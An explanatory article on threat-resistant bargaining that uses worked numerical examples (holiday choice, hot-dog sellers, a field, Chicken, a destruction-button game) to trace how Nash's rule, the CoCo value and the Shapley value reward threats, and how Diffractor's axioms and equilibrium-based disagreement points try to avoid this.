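# Threat-resistant bargaining: ROSE values and the search for a fair disagreement point

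## Bargaining, disagreement points and why threats pay

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about agreements that any party can refuse. Two or more parties can do better together than apart, but there are many ways to divide the gain, and theorists look for a rule that picks one. Most rules since John Nash's 1950 paper start from what each party would have if the talks failed. A party that would do well without a deal has less reason to concede, so it gets more. That seems reasonable, but the same rules also give a party more if it finds a way to make failure worse for the other side.

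Threat-resistant bargaining tries to set rules that don't reward threats. One worked-out proposal is the ROSE value (short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction). A writer who uses the name Diffractor on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected online forums, developed it in 2022 in a sequence of posts called *Unifying Bargaining*. The sequence starts with the older rules because the ROSE value repairs one of them.

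### Utilities and the disagreement point

Alice and Bob want to take a holiday together. They can go to the mountains or the coast, and if they can't agree, they both stay home. With Alice's payoff written first, the mountains are worth (6, 2), the coast (2, 4) and home (0, 0).

These numbers are utilities, which represent only each person's preferences among outcomes and gambles over them. Alice's 6, 2 and 0 mean that she is indifferent between the coast for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the mountains and otherwise home. Bob's numbers mean that he is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a coin flip between the coast and home. Multiplying Bob's numbers by 100, or adding 7 to each of them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so there is no fact about whether Alice's 6 is bigger than Bob's 4. A bargaining rule whose answer changed after such a relabelling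 would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

Alice and Bob can also draw lots, which lets them reach any average of the three outcomes. The line between the mountains and the coast is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which neither can gain without the other losing. Home is the disagreement point, the payoffs they get if they reach no agreement.

Nash's rule is to choose the outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. If the pair go to the mountains with probability p and to the coast otherwise, Alice expects 2 + 4p and Bob expects 4 − 2p. The product (2 + 4p)(4 − 2p) peaks at p = 3/4, where the expected payoffs are (5, 2.5) and the product is 12.5, compared with 12 for going to the mountains for certain and 8 for the coast. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the chosen outcome stays the same.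 A rule that maximized the sum would instead shift towards the outcome preferred by whoever reported the bigger numbers.

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The outcome must lie on the Pareto frontier, must not depend on the scale or zero of anyone's utility, must treat players in identical positions identically, and must not change when an option the players would not have chosen is removed. People mostly argue about the last condition, because an unused option that strongly favours Alice looks like a bargaining chip, yet removing all such options would not change the outcome. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published a rival rule in 1975 that drops this condition, but their rule also starts from the disagreement point.

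Now suppose that Bob could visit a friend if the holiday falls through, which is worth 1 to him. The disagreement point moves to (0, 1), the product becomes (2 + 4p)(3 − 2p), and the best p falls to 1/2. The payoffs are (4, 3), so Bob gets a better deal because he has a better alternative.

Suppose instead that Bob has no friend to visit, but can make home miserable for Alice without being any worse off himself, so that staying there is worth −2 to her. The disagreement point is then (−2, 0). The product is (4 + 4p)(4 − 2p), which also peaks at p = 1/2, so Alice and Bob end up at (4, 3) again. Under Nash's rule, Bob gains as much from being able to make Alice miserable as he did from having a friend to visit.

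If Bob can spoil Alice's time at home, he partly chooses the disagreement point, which Nash's 1950 paper took as given. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote a distinction that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten drew in 1972. Threats are fixed if the situation alone determines what happens when talks fail, and variable if each player can commit in advance to a retaliatory action, so that the result of failure depends on those commitments. In Nash's 1953 scheme for variable threats, the players first choose their threats, and the 1950 rule then uses the outcome those threats would produce as the disagreement point.

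### Side payments and the CoCo value

Variable threats are easiest to analyse when players have transferable utility. This means that every payoff is an amount of money, an extra dollar is worth the same to a player however many it already has, and the players can pay each other, which economists call making side payments. Multiplying Bob's payoffs by 100 then changes the bargaining problem unless Alice's are multiplied by 100 too, but adding a constant to one player's payoffs still does not.

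With side payments, the efficient thing is to do whatever makes the total largest, no matter who receives it, and settle up afterwards. Call the largest total M and the disagreement payoffs dA and dB. Nash's rule gives each player its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus, M − dA − dB. For Alice this comes to:

dA + ½(M − dA − dB) = ½M + ½(dA − dB)

Alice's fallback, dA, matters only through its difference from Bob's, dA − dB. If she can choose what she will do should talks fail, she ought to pick whatever makes this difference as large as possible, and Bob ought to pick whatever makes it as small as possible. Lowering Bob's fallback by 10 dollars helps her as much as raising her own by 10 dollars.

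So the players are in a zero-sum game over dA − dB, where one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann showed in 1928 how to solve such games. A player's maximin value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, and it secures this by choosing the strategy (possibly a randomized one) whose worst case is best. In a two-player zero-sum game, the most Alice can guarantee herself equals the least Bob can hold her to, so the game has a single value.

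Put that value into the formula and the result is the CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive value. Write A and B for the payoffs to Alice and Bob, which depend on what both of them do. Then:

Alice's CoCo value = ½ max(A + B) + ½ val(A − B)

Bob's CoCo value = ½ max(A + B) − ½ val(A − B)

Here max(A + B) is the largest total the two could reach by acting together, and val(A − B) is the value to Alice of the zero-sum game in which she tries to raise A − B and Bob tries to lower it.

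Kalai and Kalai derive the formula differently. Alice's payoff A is the sum of (A + B)/2 and (A − B)/2, and Bob's payoff B is the sum of (A + B)/2 and (B − A)/2. Any two-player game with money therefore splits into one game in which the players want exactly the same thing and another in which they want exactly opposite things. Under the CoCo value, the players cooperate fully on the shared part, and their equal shares are then adjusted by the value of the opposed part. They never play the opposed game. Its value measures how much one player could outdo the other, and is used only to set the size of the side payment.

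There are good arguments for this rule. Once players can sign binding contracts, many outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own strategy, so self-interest alone doesn't single out a division. Kalai and Kalai propose the CoCo value as a natural choice. They point out that Nash, Raiffa, Selten, and Kalai with Rosenthal had all proposed solutions for games with variable threats, and that these all coincide with the CoCo value in two-player games with transferable utility. They also derive the value from a few axioms about efficiency, fairness and stability.

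It works well in friendly examples, such as one in which two hot-dog sellers, Alice and Bob, each choose between the beach and the airport. Alice sells twice as efficiently as Bob, the beach has twice as many customers as the airport, and if both pick the same place they halve each other's profits.

| | Bob at the beach | Bob at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at the beach | (100, 50) | (200, 50) |
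| Alice at the airport | (100, 100) | (50, 25) |

The largest total is 250, with Alice at the beach and Bob at the airport. If each player instead tries to maximize their lead over the other, both go to the beach, where Alice is 50 ahead. Each player's CoCo value is half the total plus or minus half of Alice's lead, which gives Alice 125 + 25 = 150 and Bob 125 − 25 = 100. Alice therefore takes the beach, earns 200 and pays Bob 50 to stay away. In the third post of the sequence, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor accepts the CoCo answer for this kind of game.

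A smaller game will be more useful later. Bob owns a field, and Alice can do nothing except pay him. If Bob keeps the field, the payoffs to Alice and Bob are (0, 40). If he shares it, they are (60, 30), which gives the largest total, 90. In the zero-sum game over the difference between their payoffs, Bob prefers to keep the field, because that puts Alice 40 behind, whereas sharing would put her 30 ahead. Each player's CoCo value is half the largest total, adjusted by half of that 40-point gap, so Alice gets 45 − 20 = 25 and Bob gets 45 + 20 = 65. Bob shares the field and Alice pays him 35 to reach these values. The total rises from 40 to 90 and they split the gain equally, so each is 25 better off than if Bob had kept the field.

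The CoCo value also never leaves a player below its maximin value. Suppose Alice plays the strategy that guarantees her the most money. Whatever Bob does in reply, half of A + B plus half of A − B equals A, which is at least her maximin value. The largest possible total is at least A + B, and her best strategy in the contest does at least as well as this one, so her CoCo value is at least her maximin value too. But this guarantee is only as good as the maximin value itself, and here Bob has some influence over how low Alice's can go.

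### More players, and one rule behind the rest

Bargaining among three or more players requires a way to decide how much each contributed. The usual one is the Shapley value, which averages a player's marginal contribution to a growing coalition over all the orders in which the players could join.

Suppose Carol owns a workshop that earns 60 with one employee, 90 with two, and nothing without her. Carol and her two possible employees, Dan and Eve, arrive in a random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the earnings. Carol adds 0 if she comes first, 60 if second and 90 if last, so her Shapley value, the average over the six possible orders, is 50. Dan adds 60 if he arrives after Carol but before Eve, 30 if he arrives last, and nothing if he arrives before Carol. His average is 20, and so is Eve's. The three shares add up to the full 90.

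In a two-player game, Alice arrives first half the time and collects what she is worth alone, v(Alice). The other half of the time she arrives second and collects M − v(Bob). Her average payoff is ½M + ½(v(Alice) − v(Bob)), which has the same form as the expression that led to the CoCo value.

We still need to define how much a player or a coalition is worth alone. This is obvious in the workshop, where nothing outside matters, but it usually depends on what everybody else does. The CoCo approach measures a coalition by the result of a zero-sum game against everybody outside it, in which each side maximizes its own total minus the other's. With n players, a player's CoCo value is a weighted sum of these results over all the coalitions S that include the player, with the Shapley weights (|S| − 1)!(n − |S|)!/n!, where |S| is the number of members of S. The coalition of everybody has no opponent,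 so its result is the largest total the players can achieve.

Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* extends the CoCo value to games without money. Any point on the Pareto frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the players' utilities, and the weights can serve as exchange rates for an imaginary currency. A point on the frontier is a solution if converting everyone's utility into the currency at that point's rates, computing the CoCo value, and converting back gives the same point.

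In the holiday example, Alice loses 2 for every 1 that Bob gains along the line from the mountains to the coast, so her weight is 1 and his is 2. With Bob's utility counted double, every point on the line has a total of 10. Either of them can refuse to go, which puts both at zero, so neither can get ahead in the contest over the difference. The CoCo value therefore divides the 10 into 5 and 5. Converting Bob's 5 back into his own units gives (5, 2.5), which is the Nash solution. The weights also explain why worsening Alice's time at home by 2 helped Bob as much as improving his own fallback by 1.

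In the second post of the sequence, Diffractor shows that the Nash solution, the CoCo value and the Shapley value are special cases of one rule. Harsanyi had reached the same rule in 1963, as Diffractor acknowledges, by asking how Nash's theory of variable threats should extend to many players. Diffractor started instead from the CoCo value and tried to remove its reliance on money. That two different approaches led to the same rule is decent evidence that it is a natural one. Because the rule generalizes the CoCo value, a fault in how the CoCo value handles threats probably also affects games with more players or without money.

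### A device that Bob never uses

In the field example, Bob now has a device with a button that makes Alice lose 200 when he presses it. Bob neither gains nor loses by pressing it, and he can do so whether he keeps the field or shares it.

| Bob's choice | Alice | Bob | Total | Alice minus Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Share | 60 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Keep and press | −200 | 40 | −160 | −240 |
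| Share and press | −140 | 30 | −110 | −170 |

The largest total is still 90, reached when Bob shares the field and leaves the button alone. But in the contest over the difference, Bob can now "keep and press", which puts Alice 240 behind. Her CoCo value falls to 45 − 120 = −75, and Bob's rises to 45 + 120 = 165. Bob shares the field as before, and Alice pays him 135 for the use of something worth 60 to her, which leaves her worse off than if she had never met him.

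The device took 200 from Alice in the hypothetical contest and moved 100 from her to Bob in the real settlement. In general, if a player gains an option that would take 1,000 from the other side at no loss to itself, and can combine it with any of its other actions, its CoCo value rises by 500. The option doesn't have to be useful to the player, who never has to exercise it.

A threat gains Bob less if carrying it out also hurts him. If he loses 50 by pressing the button, "keep and press" leaves him with −10 and Alice with −200, a gap of 190. Alice then ends up with −50 and Bob with 140. The device is worth 75 to him, half the difference between the 200 Alice would lose if he pressed the button and the 50 he would lose. If he would lose as much as Alice, the device is worth nothing.

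This is an advantage over a cruder method, which uses each player's maximin value as its worth alone in the Shapley formula. Suppose Bob loses 200 by pressing the button. Alice's maximin value is −200, since Bob could still press it, and Bob's is 40, since he doesn't have to. The crude method therefore gives Alice −75, as though Bob were certainly willing to ruin himself, while the CoCo value gives her 25. Kalai and Kalai make a similar criticism of a "bridge" solution that many authors use, which they think overlooks the credibility of threats. But the CoCo value only partly accounts for credibility. If Bob loses 50 by pressing the button, he would be foolish to press it once the talks had failed, yet the formula still gives him an extra 75 for having it.

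Besides producing an unfair division, the rule can lead both players to waste resources on threats. Suppose that anybody can build such a device for 30 before the bargaining begins. If neither builds one, Alice gets 25 and Bob 65. Building one alone raises the builder's share by 100, a net gain of 70. If the other has already built one, building a second restores the original shares, which is also a net gain of 70 for the second builder. So both build, the devices cancel out, and Alice finishes with −5 and Bob with 35. Every settlement is efficient, in the sense that nobody presses a button and Bob always shares the field, but the rule does not stop the two from wasting 60 on devices beforehand.

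Diffractor made this complaint in 2022, towards the end of the second post, and built the third post around it. Theorists had been writing about variable threats since 1953, so they already knew that threats affect the outcome. Diffractor's complaint is that once people adopt the rule and know that others have adopted it, it "incentivizes everyone to invent increasingly nasty ways to hurt their foes", as *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* puts it. Bob has no interest in taking 200 from Alice. He would press the button in the hypothetical fight only because he knows that Alice will settle, and that the settlement will split the difference from wherever the fight leaves them.

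## What a threat is, and which axiom must go

Under Nash's rule, being able to make Alice miserable at home improved Bob's holiday as much as having a friend to visit did. To reward him only for having the friend, we need a way to distinguish the two.

Informally, a threat is usually defined as an action that the threatener would want to carry out only for its effect on somebody else's choice. One way to test for this is to imagine that the other person can't hear the threatener. If the holiday fell through and Alice couldn't hear Bob, he would still visit his friend, because he likes his friend, but he wouldn't spoil Alice's time at home, because he gets nothing out of it.

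### Offers, refusals and harms that someone wants anyway

Two small games from Kalai and Kalai show the difference between an offer and a threat. In one, Alice can do nothing, which leaves both players with 0, or make a sacrifice that gives her −1 and Bob 3. Under the CoCo value she makes the sacrifice and Bob pays her 2, so each ends up with 1. Her demand for payment is an offer because, if Bob had no way of paying, she would decline for her own sake, since 0 is better than −1.

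In the other game, Alice can leave a shared lawn dry, which again leaves both with 0, or water it, which is worth 1 to her and 5 to Bob. If Bob couldn't pay her, she would water the lawn anyway, since 1 is better than 0. So "I won't water it unless you pay me" is a threat by the informal test, though a mild one. The CoCo value doesn't take into account whether Alice is making a threat. Alice waters the lawn, Bob pays her 2, and each ends up with 3.

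Refusing to trade is a threat in some cases but not in others. Suppose a company tells a supplier to cut its prices by 5 per cent or lose the contract. If the company has found somebody cheaper, it would leave at the current price even if it gave no warning, so the warning helps the supplier. If it has found nobody cheaper and would be worse off leaving, the same words are a threat.

Harm alone doesn't make a threat either. If Bob plays the drums at night because he enjoys it, Alice suffers and might sensibly pay him to stop. But he isn't threatening her, because he would drum even if he expected no payment. If he took up the drums because he had heard that Alice pays people to stop, the drumming would be a threat.

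The test sometimes gives an answer that many people won't like. Suppose Alice proposes a division of 10 dollars, and Bob can either accept it or leave both of them with nothing. Bob announces that he will refuse anything below 5. Refusing an offer of 4 would cost him 4 dollars, so his policy is worth having only if it changes what Alice proposes, and the test counts it as a threat. People who think one should never give in to threats often think Bob's policy is reasonable. To exempt it, they have to add a view about which division is fair, which the test doesn't include.

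Game theorists often define a threat more narrowly, as an announced response that would hurt both players. That would exclude Bob's device in the field example, because pressing the button doesn't hurt him. The informal test covers it, since his only reason to press the button is its effect on Alice. *Credible Threats* (2025) mainly treats a threat as a form of message, but it also gives an alternative meaning, a dangerous feature of the situation, such as a choice that would hurt another player. Only this second kind matters for the CoCo value. Bob never has to mention his device, because the formula already includes everything he could do.

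### Chicken, with and without a steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs, with Alice's first, are these:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | (3, 3) | (1, 5) |
| Alice goes straight | (5, 1) | (−10, −10) |

Alice isn't making a threat if she goes straight because she expects Bob to swerve and prefers 5 to 3. But if she announces that she will go straight whatever Bob does, she commits to crashing if he doesn't swerve, which she would much rather avoid. This is a threat because the commitment is worth making only if it gets Bob to swerve. Bob can reply that he will crash into her if she insists on the unequal outcome. That is also a threat, because if she really won't turn, he does better by swerving.

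Now suppose both have resolved never to give in to threats. Each considers their own course settled and the other's a threat to ignore, so they collide. We would have to know whose choice came first to say which of them is making the threat, and the table doesn't show that.

Next, suppose that Alice's car came from the factory without a steering wheel, and that Bob knows this. She can only go straight, so Bob has no threat to resist, any more than if a boulder were rolling towards him. He gets 1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so he should swerve, and Alice gets 5.

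If somebody then fits a steering wheel to Alice's car, the two drivers are in identical positions. A rule that treats them identically and wastes nothing gives each of them 3, which is 2 less than Alice got when she couldn't swerve.

The CoCo value avoids this result, but in an odd way. It gives Alice 3 whether or not she has a steering wheel. When she doesn't, Bob's payoff is 4 below hers if he swerves and equal to hers if he crashes, so crashing is his best move in the hypothetical contest over the difference between their payoffs. The total of 6 therefore splits equally, and Alice has to pay Bob 2 to swerve, even though he would have swerved without payment.

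### The destruction game

Diffractor turned the informal idea into an axiom by adding buttons to a game and requiring that they make no difference. Take any game, and let each player choose, alongside any ordinary action, how much of every player's utility to destroy. Player *i* can destroy any amount d(i, j) of player *j*'s utility, from zero up to a cap D(i, j). Using the buttons is free. If U(j) is what player *j* would have received in the original game, then in the new one:

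payoff to *j* = U(j) − the sum of d(i, j) over all players *i*

This is the destruction game. A bargaining rule satisfies threat resistance if, for every game and every set of caps, it gives the same answer for the destruction game as for the original. The caps must be finite, because otherwise there would be no worst outcome and some of the maximums and minimums in the theory wouldn't exist.

The caps are part of the description of the game, and they can differ. One player can have a devastating button and another a feeble one, or one whose cap is zero and which does nothing at all. This matters more than it might seem to, because the CoCo value would pass a version of the axiom in which everybody had the same cap. If Alice can destroy up to D(A, B) of Bob's utility, and he can destroy up to D(B, A) of hers, then her CoCo value changes by:

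½ (D(A, B) − D(B, A))

With equal caps this is zero. An axiom that covered only equal buttons would not apply to any case where one side has the advantage, as Bob does in the field example.

The axiom covers only buttons that take away the same amount whatever the other player does and that neither help nor hurt the player who presses them. It therefore does not cover conditional threats, which do harm only if the victim responds in the wrong way. And if Bob gets one cent's worth of pleasure from pressing his button, he wants to press it for its own sake, and threat resistance alone no longer settles what Alice owes him. That would be a serious loophole, since Bob could build a button he slightly enjoyed pressing and be paid for it.

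Continuity, the requirement that a small change in the payoffs makes only a small change in the solution, closes the loophole. If Bob gets no pleasure from pressing the button, Alice owes him nothing for it. If he gets a cent's worth, the game is almost the same, so she can owe him only a little, and that amount must shrink towards zero as his pleasure does. The same reasoning applies if pressing the button costs him a cent. Diffractor also wants continuity because Alice could undo a tiny shift in Bob's preferences by promising him a tiny payment, and then bargain with him as before.

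Continuity and threat resistance are hard to satisfy together. Adjusting the CoCo formula so that each player puts less weight on the other's losses keeps continuity but still rewards threats. If we instead start from whatever Bob would do to please himself, his button no longer matters, but continuity fails, because a tiny change in his tastes can change which action he likes best and leave Alice with a very different fallback.

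### The axioms behind the CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule for two-player games with money that satisfies six axioms. One of them, that a player can't gain from having less information, matters only when players have private information. That leaves the five that Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, list for games in which everybody knows the payoffs:

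- **Pareto efficiency.** The players' values add up to the largest total they could reach together.
- **Shift invariance.** Adding a constant to one player's payoff in every outcome adds the same constant to that player's value and leaves the other's alone.
- **Payoff dominance.** If one player's payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome, that player's value is at least as high.
- **Invariance to redundant strategies.** Adding or removing an action that is equivalent to a random mixture of a player's other actions changes nothing.
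- **Action monotonicity.** A player never does worse for having more available actions.

Together, these axioms reward threats, though none of them mentions threats and each sounds reasonable. A game even simpler than the field shows how. Alice has 40 dollars and no decisions to make. Bob has no money, only a button that destroys her 40 dollars, and he doesn't care whether he presses it. The payoffs are (40, 0) if he leaves it alone and (0, 0) if he presses it. The largest total is 40, and in the contest over the difference Bob can reduce the difference to zero by pressing the button, so the CoCo value is (20, 20).

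The proof that the axioms require this answer starts from a different game and changes it one step at a time.

1. Suppose that Bob's button is jammed and is about to destroy the money whatever he does. Alice has a button of her own, marked "settle", which prevents this and gives each of them 20. The possible outcomes are (0, 0) and (20, 20), and the two players do equally well in both. Now add a cent to Bob's payoff in each outcome. By payoff dominance his value is at least as high as Alice's, and by shift invariance we can take the cent away again. The same works for any smaller amount, and for Alice as well as for Bob, so their values are equal. By efficiency the values add up to 40, so each player gets 20.

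2. Somebody unjams Bob's button, so that he can now leave the money alone. He has gained an action, so by action monotonicity he still gets at least 20. The largest total is still 40, so Alice gets at most 20.

3. Somebody takes away Alice's settle button. By action monotonicity she can't gain from losing an action, so she still gets at most 20. The total is still 40, so Bob gets at least 20. This is the original game.

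A mirror-image argument, in which Bob has the settle button, shows that Alice gets at least 20. So each of them gets exactly 20.

Kalai and Kalai's general proof works the same way. Shift invariance makes the players' CoCo values equal, and the settle button then gives each player that value. Instead of jamming a button, the proof limits one player to the strategy that does best in the contest over the difference. That strategy may be a random mixture of actions, so the proof needs the axiom about redundant strategies.

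In step 1, Bob gets 20 because he has no way to stop the damage. Alice would happily press the settle button, just as she would pay to have a faulty machine switched off. In step 2 he gains a way to stop the damage, and action monotonicity lets him keep the 20, which turns his threat into a claim on her money. Step 3 is somewhat suspect too, because a button that lets Alice give Bob 20 dollars is something he can pressure her into pressing.

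### Which axiom to drop

Without Bob's button, the only possible outcome is (40, 0), and efficiency, payoff dominance and shift invariance together make it the solution. Adding the button turns this into a destruction game, where threat resistance requires the solution to stay at (40, 0) but the five axioms require (20, 20). So anyone who wants threat resistance has to give up at least one of the five. The contradiction doesn't determine which one, and someone who likes all five could reject threat resistance instead.

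Dropping efficiency would mean settling for less than the players could have. Dropping shift invariance would let a deal over a field depend on how much money Alice has at home. Dropping the axiom about redundant strategies wouldn't help, because the argument about the 40 dollars doesn't rely on it.

Payoff dominance is a more serious candidate, since it introduces the equal split, but Kalai and Kalai describe several rules that satisfy the other four axioms and still reward threats. One gives each player its maximin value and divides the surplus in a fixed proportion. If Alice's share of the surplus is 70 per cent, she keeps all 40 dollars when Bob has no button but only 28 when he has one. Payoff dominance itself offers some protection, because it prevents a player from gaining by a threat that would hurt that player more than the victim.

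That leaves action monotonicity, the axiom Diffractor rejects. The game of Chicken gives an independent reason to doubt it, since Alice got 5 without a steering wheel and 3 with one.

Other sets of axioms lead to the same value, and they needn't include action monotonicity. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a short list that singles out a value for any number of players, which in two-player games equals the value of Kalai and Kalai. One such list requires additivity across unrelated games, efficiency, symmetry, and that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Its last axiom is that everybody receives the same amount if no group has an effective threat, meaning that no group can guarantee itself a lead over everybody else. In the game about the 40 dollars, Alice can't guarantee a lead because Bob could press his button, so each of them gets 20. Somebody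 starting from this list would reject the last axiom instead, and would find the choice easier, because that axiom treats Alice's money as up for division as soon as Bob can destroy it.

### The case for keeping action monotonicity

Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that in games without binding agreements, extra options often hurt the player who has them. They defend the axiom from the point of view of an arbiter, who wants the players to reveal everything they could do because the best joint plan might depend on it. It is therefore natural to reward players for revealing options, or at least not to punish them.

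Their main example, in the longer paper, is about two neighbours who share a lawn. Either can water it, which is worth 1 to the one who does the work and 5 to the other. If neither does, both get 0. It seems fair for one to water the lawn and receive 2 from the other, so that each gets 3. Then Bob's sprinkler breaks. Alice would water the lawn in any case, so a rule that ignored threats might let Bob pay her nothing, leaving him with 5 and her with 1. Kalai and Kalai object that the neighbour who can't help would then do better than the one who can. Each neighbour would also have a reason to break their own sprinkler first.

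This is Chicken with one player's steering wheel removed and a dry lawn in place of the crash. In both games, one player can't give way, and the other can either accept 1, leaving the first player with 5, or refuse and make things worse for both. It seems wrong for Bob to demand compensation from Alice for not crashing into her, but reasonable for Alice to demand it from Bob for watering a lawn they share. An axiom that depends only on the payoffs can't support both judgments.

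Kalai and Kalai also argue that both players can make commitments. Bob could refuse to discuss payment and wait for Alice to water the lawn. But Alice could leave first, with an irrevocable instruction to her gardener to water it only if Bob pays her 4, and then she would get 5 and he would get 1. Kalai and Kalai conclude that an arbiter has to balance these contradictory commitments. By the informal test, though, the two commitments aren't equivalent. Alice would rather have a watered lawn than a dry one, so her instruction makes sense only because of its effect on Bob, whereas Bob merely keeps money that he would want to keep anyway. Kalai and Kalai accept that if the lawn belonged to Alice and Bob only enjoyed looking at it, charging him might be unfair, and it might be more reasonable for her to water it for nothing.

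Diffractor's reply to the axiom distinguishes being stuck with a harmful action from choosing it. If an accident has jammed Bob's button, Alice can pay to stop the damage without encouraging anyone, because nobody chose to put her in that position. If Bob can leave the button alone, paying him gives him and everyone else a reason to build more such buttons. So his share can reasonably fall when he regains control of the button, even though he has gained an option.

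The reply also suggests how to handle the sprinklers. If Bob breaks his own sprinkler on purpose, the bargaining rule should apply to the larger game in which breaking it was one of his moves. Similarly, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window has chosen to go straight, and the game is still ordinary Chicken, in which each driver gets 3. Under this approach, nobody gains by disabling themselves, but it works only if the other player can tell sabotage from an accident. Otherwise, a rule without action monotonicity gives people a reason to hide or destroy useful options and then claim bad luck.

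So either choice can encourage waste, because people have a reason to build devices like Bob's with action monotonicity and to break their own sprinklers without it. But Alice gains 2 by losing her steering wheel, and would gain the same 2 if the crash were a hundred times worse. Under the CoCo value, Bob gains half the damage his button can do, so he always has a reason to build a more destructive one.

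## Disagreement points taken from each side's own best alternative

The CoCo value rewards Bob for his device because it takes the fallback from a contest in which each player only wants to finish ahead of the other. An obvious repair is to let the players still split the gains from a deal, but take the fallback from a less hostile source. Game theorists have tried the payoff each player can guarantee itself, the outcome of an equilibrium, and the result of each player acting to please itself.

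### What each player can guarantee itself

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe Lloyd Shapley's procedure, which uses the players' maximin values as the disagreement point and then applies Nash's rule. Roger Myerson's textbook *Game Theory* (1991) lists the same choice alongside two others: an equilibrium the players have some reason to expect, and Nash's variable threats.

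Each player has exactly one maximin value, and finding it doesn't require predicting what the other side would do. Using these values as the disagreement point also ensures that no player ends up with less than it could have secured without an agreement. In the field example without the device, Alice can guarantee herself 0 and Bob can guarantee himself 40, so they get 25 and 65, the same as under the CoCo value.

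A player's maximin value is the most they can guarantee themselves whatever the other player does, including things that would badly hurt the other player. That is why Bob profited from his device under this method even when pressing it would have ruined him. The method gives a stranger result in Chicken. If both cars have steering wheels, each driver can guarantee 1 by swerving, and each gets 3. If Alice's car has no steering wheel, Bob could crash into her, so her maximin value is −10, while his is still 1. The largest total is 6, which is 15 more than the sum of the maximin values, and each player gets their own maximin value plus half of that surplus. Alice gets −2.5 and Bob gets 8.5. She pays him 7.5 to swerve, though he would have swerved without payment and left her with 5.

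The fallback in that calculation, (−10, 1), combines payoffs from two different outcomes, so the players could not end up there if the talks failed. Alice gets −10 only if Bob crashes, and then he gets −10 too.

### An equilibrium as the fallback

Diffractor's main suggestion in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* avoids this by requiring each player's fallback action to be a best reply to the other's, as in a Nash equilibrium. The argument for the requirement is that if negotiations do occasionally break down, players won't regret a fallback that was a best reply, as they would one chosen only because the other side hated it.

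In the version of the field example where Bob loses 50 by pressing the button, the CoCo value gave Alice −50 and Bob 140. In equilibrium, Bob keeps the field and doesn't press the button, so the fallback is (0, 40). Alice then gets 25 and Bob gets 65, as though the button didn't exist. Alice also has a reason to sign this deal, since she would get 0 without it. She would have been foolish to sign the CoCo settlement if she knew that Bob wouldn't press the button.

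A commenter on Diffractor's post makes the related suggestion that the disagreement point should be whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. The commenter notes that nobody can observe this if the players always agree, and so proposes assuming that agreement sometimes fails and using the results observed when it does.

Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria to Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently, but in a correlated equilibrium they may all respond to a shared source of chance, as long as nobody gains by ignoring it. The usual example is a traffic light. In the game of Chicken, a light could show green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances. If Bob obeys it, Alice does best to obey it too. On red she gets 1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, and on green she gets 5 by going straight and 3 by swerving. Each driver's expected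 payoff is 3. If each driver tossed a coin instead, they would crash a quarter of the time and each expect −0.25.

The light works by mixing two Nash equilibria, the one where Alice goes straight and the one where Bob does. Any mixture of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, because the players can flip another shared coin to decide which to follow. The payoffs from correlated equilibria therefore form a convex set, one without gaps or dents, which much of the mathematics of bargaining requires. The payoffs from Nash equilibria needn't form a convex set. Correlated equilibria are also easier to find. The condition that a player can't gain by ignoring the signal is a linear inequality in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a computer can solve for them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Finding a Nash equilibrium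 is hard in general. Simple learning procedures also converge on correlated equilibria in reasonable time, although Diffractor doesn't know of a good one that converges on the efficient ones.

Unfortunately, there are usually many such equilibria. In Chicken, the light could favour Alice nine times out of ten, or always, and both drivers would still do best to obey it. So every point on the line from (5, 1) to (1, 5) is a possible disagreement point. Each point already gives the largest possible total, 6, so there is nothing left to split. Alice gets anything from 1 to 5, depending only on which equilibrium is chosen as the disagreement point. She and Bob would have to bargain over that choice, which is the kind of question the disagreement point was meant to settle.

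Another commenter wondered whether the players could bargain over the fallback, then over the fallback for that bargain, and so on. If the set of candidates shrank at each round, the players would eventually care so little about which remaining candidate was chosen that one could let the other choose. The commenter admitted that nothing guarantees the set will shrink. In Chicken it isn't clear why it would, because the players' interests are exactly opposed along the whole line.

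With three or more players, another problem arises because the Shapley formula requires a value for each coalition acting alone, and that value can depend on whether the other players cooperate. Suppose Carol, Dan and Eve sell the same product, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units sold. Carol has no costs, while Dan and Eve each pay 3 per unit. Together the three can earn 36 by having Carol sell 6 units at a price of 6. If all three compete, Carol earns 20.25 in equilibrium. If Dan and Eve act as a single seller, they sell less and Carol earns 25.

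Either figure could be what Carol is worth alone. Dan's value is ambiguous in the same way, at 2.25 or 4, and so is Eve's. The Shapley formula gives Carol 25 of the 36 if outsiders stay separate and 26 if they combine. Diffractor mentions both conventions and finds no reason to choose between them. Carol's market has only one equilibrium under each convention, but in a game like Chicken, somebody would also have to pick an equilibrium for every coalition. Diffractor called the proposal "a fairly dissatisfying solution", though one aimed at the right problem.

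### Whatever each player likes best

If only one player has a decision to make, the difficulty of choosing among equilibria mostly disappears. The fallback is whatever that player would do for its own sake. Each side maximizes its own payoff, and the two then split the gain from doing better together. Under this rule, Bob benefits from having a friend to visit but not from spoiling Alice's time at home, as the informal test for a threat seemed to require.

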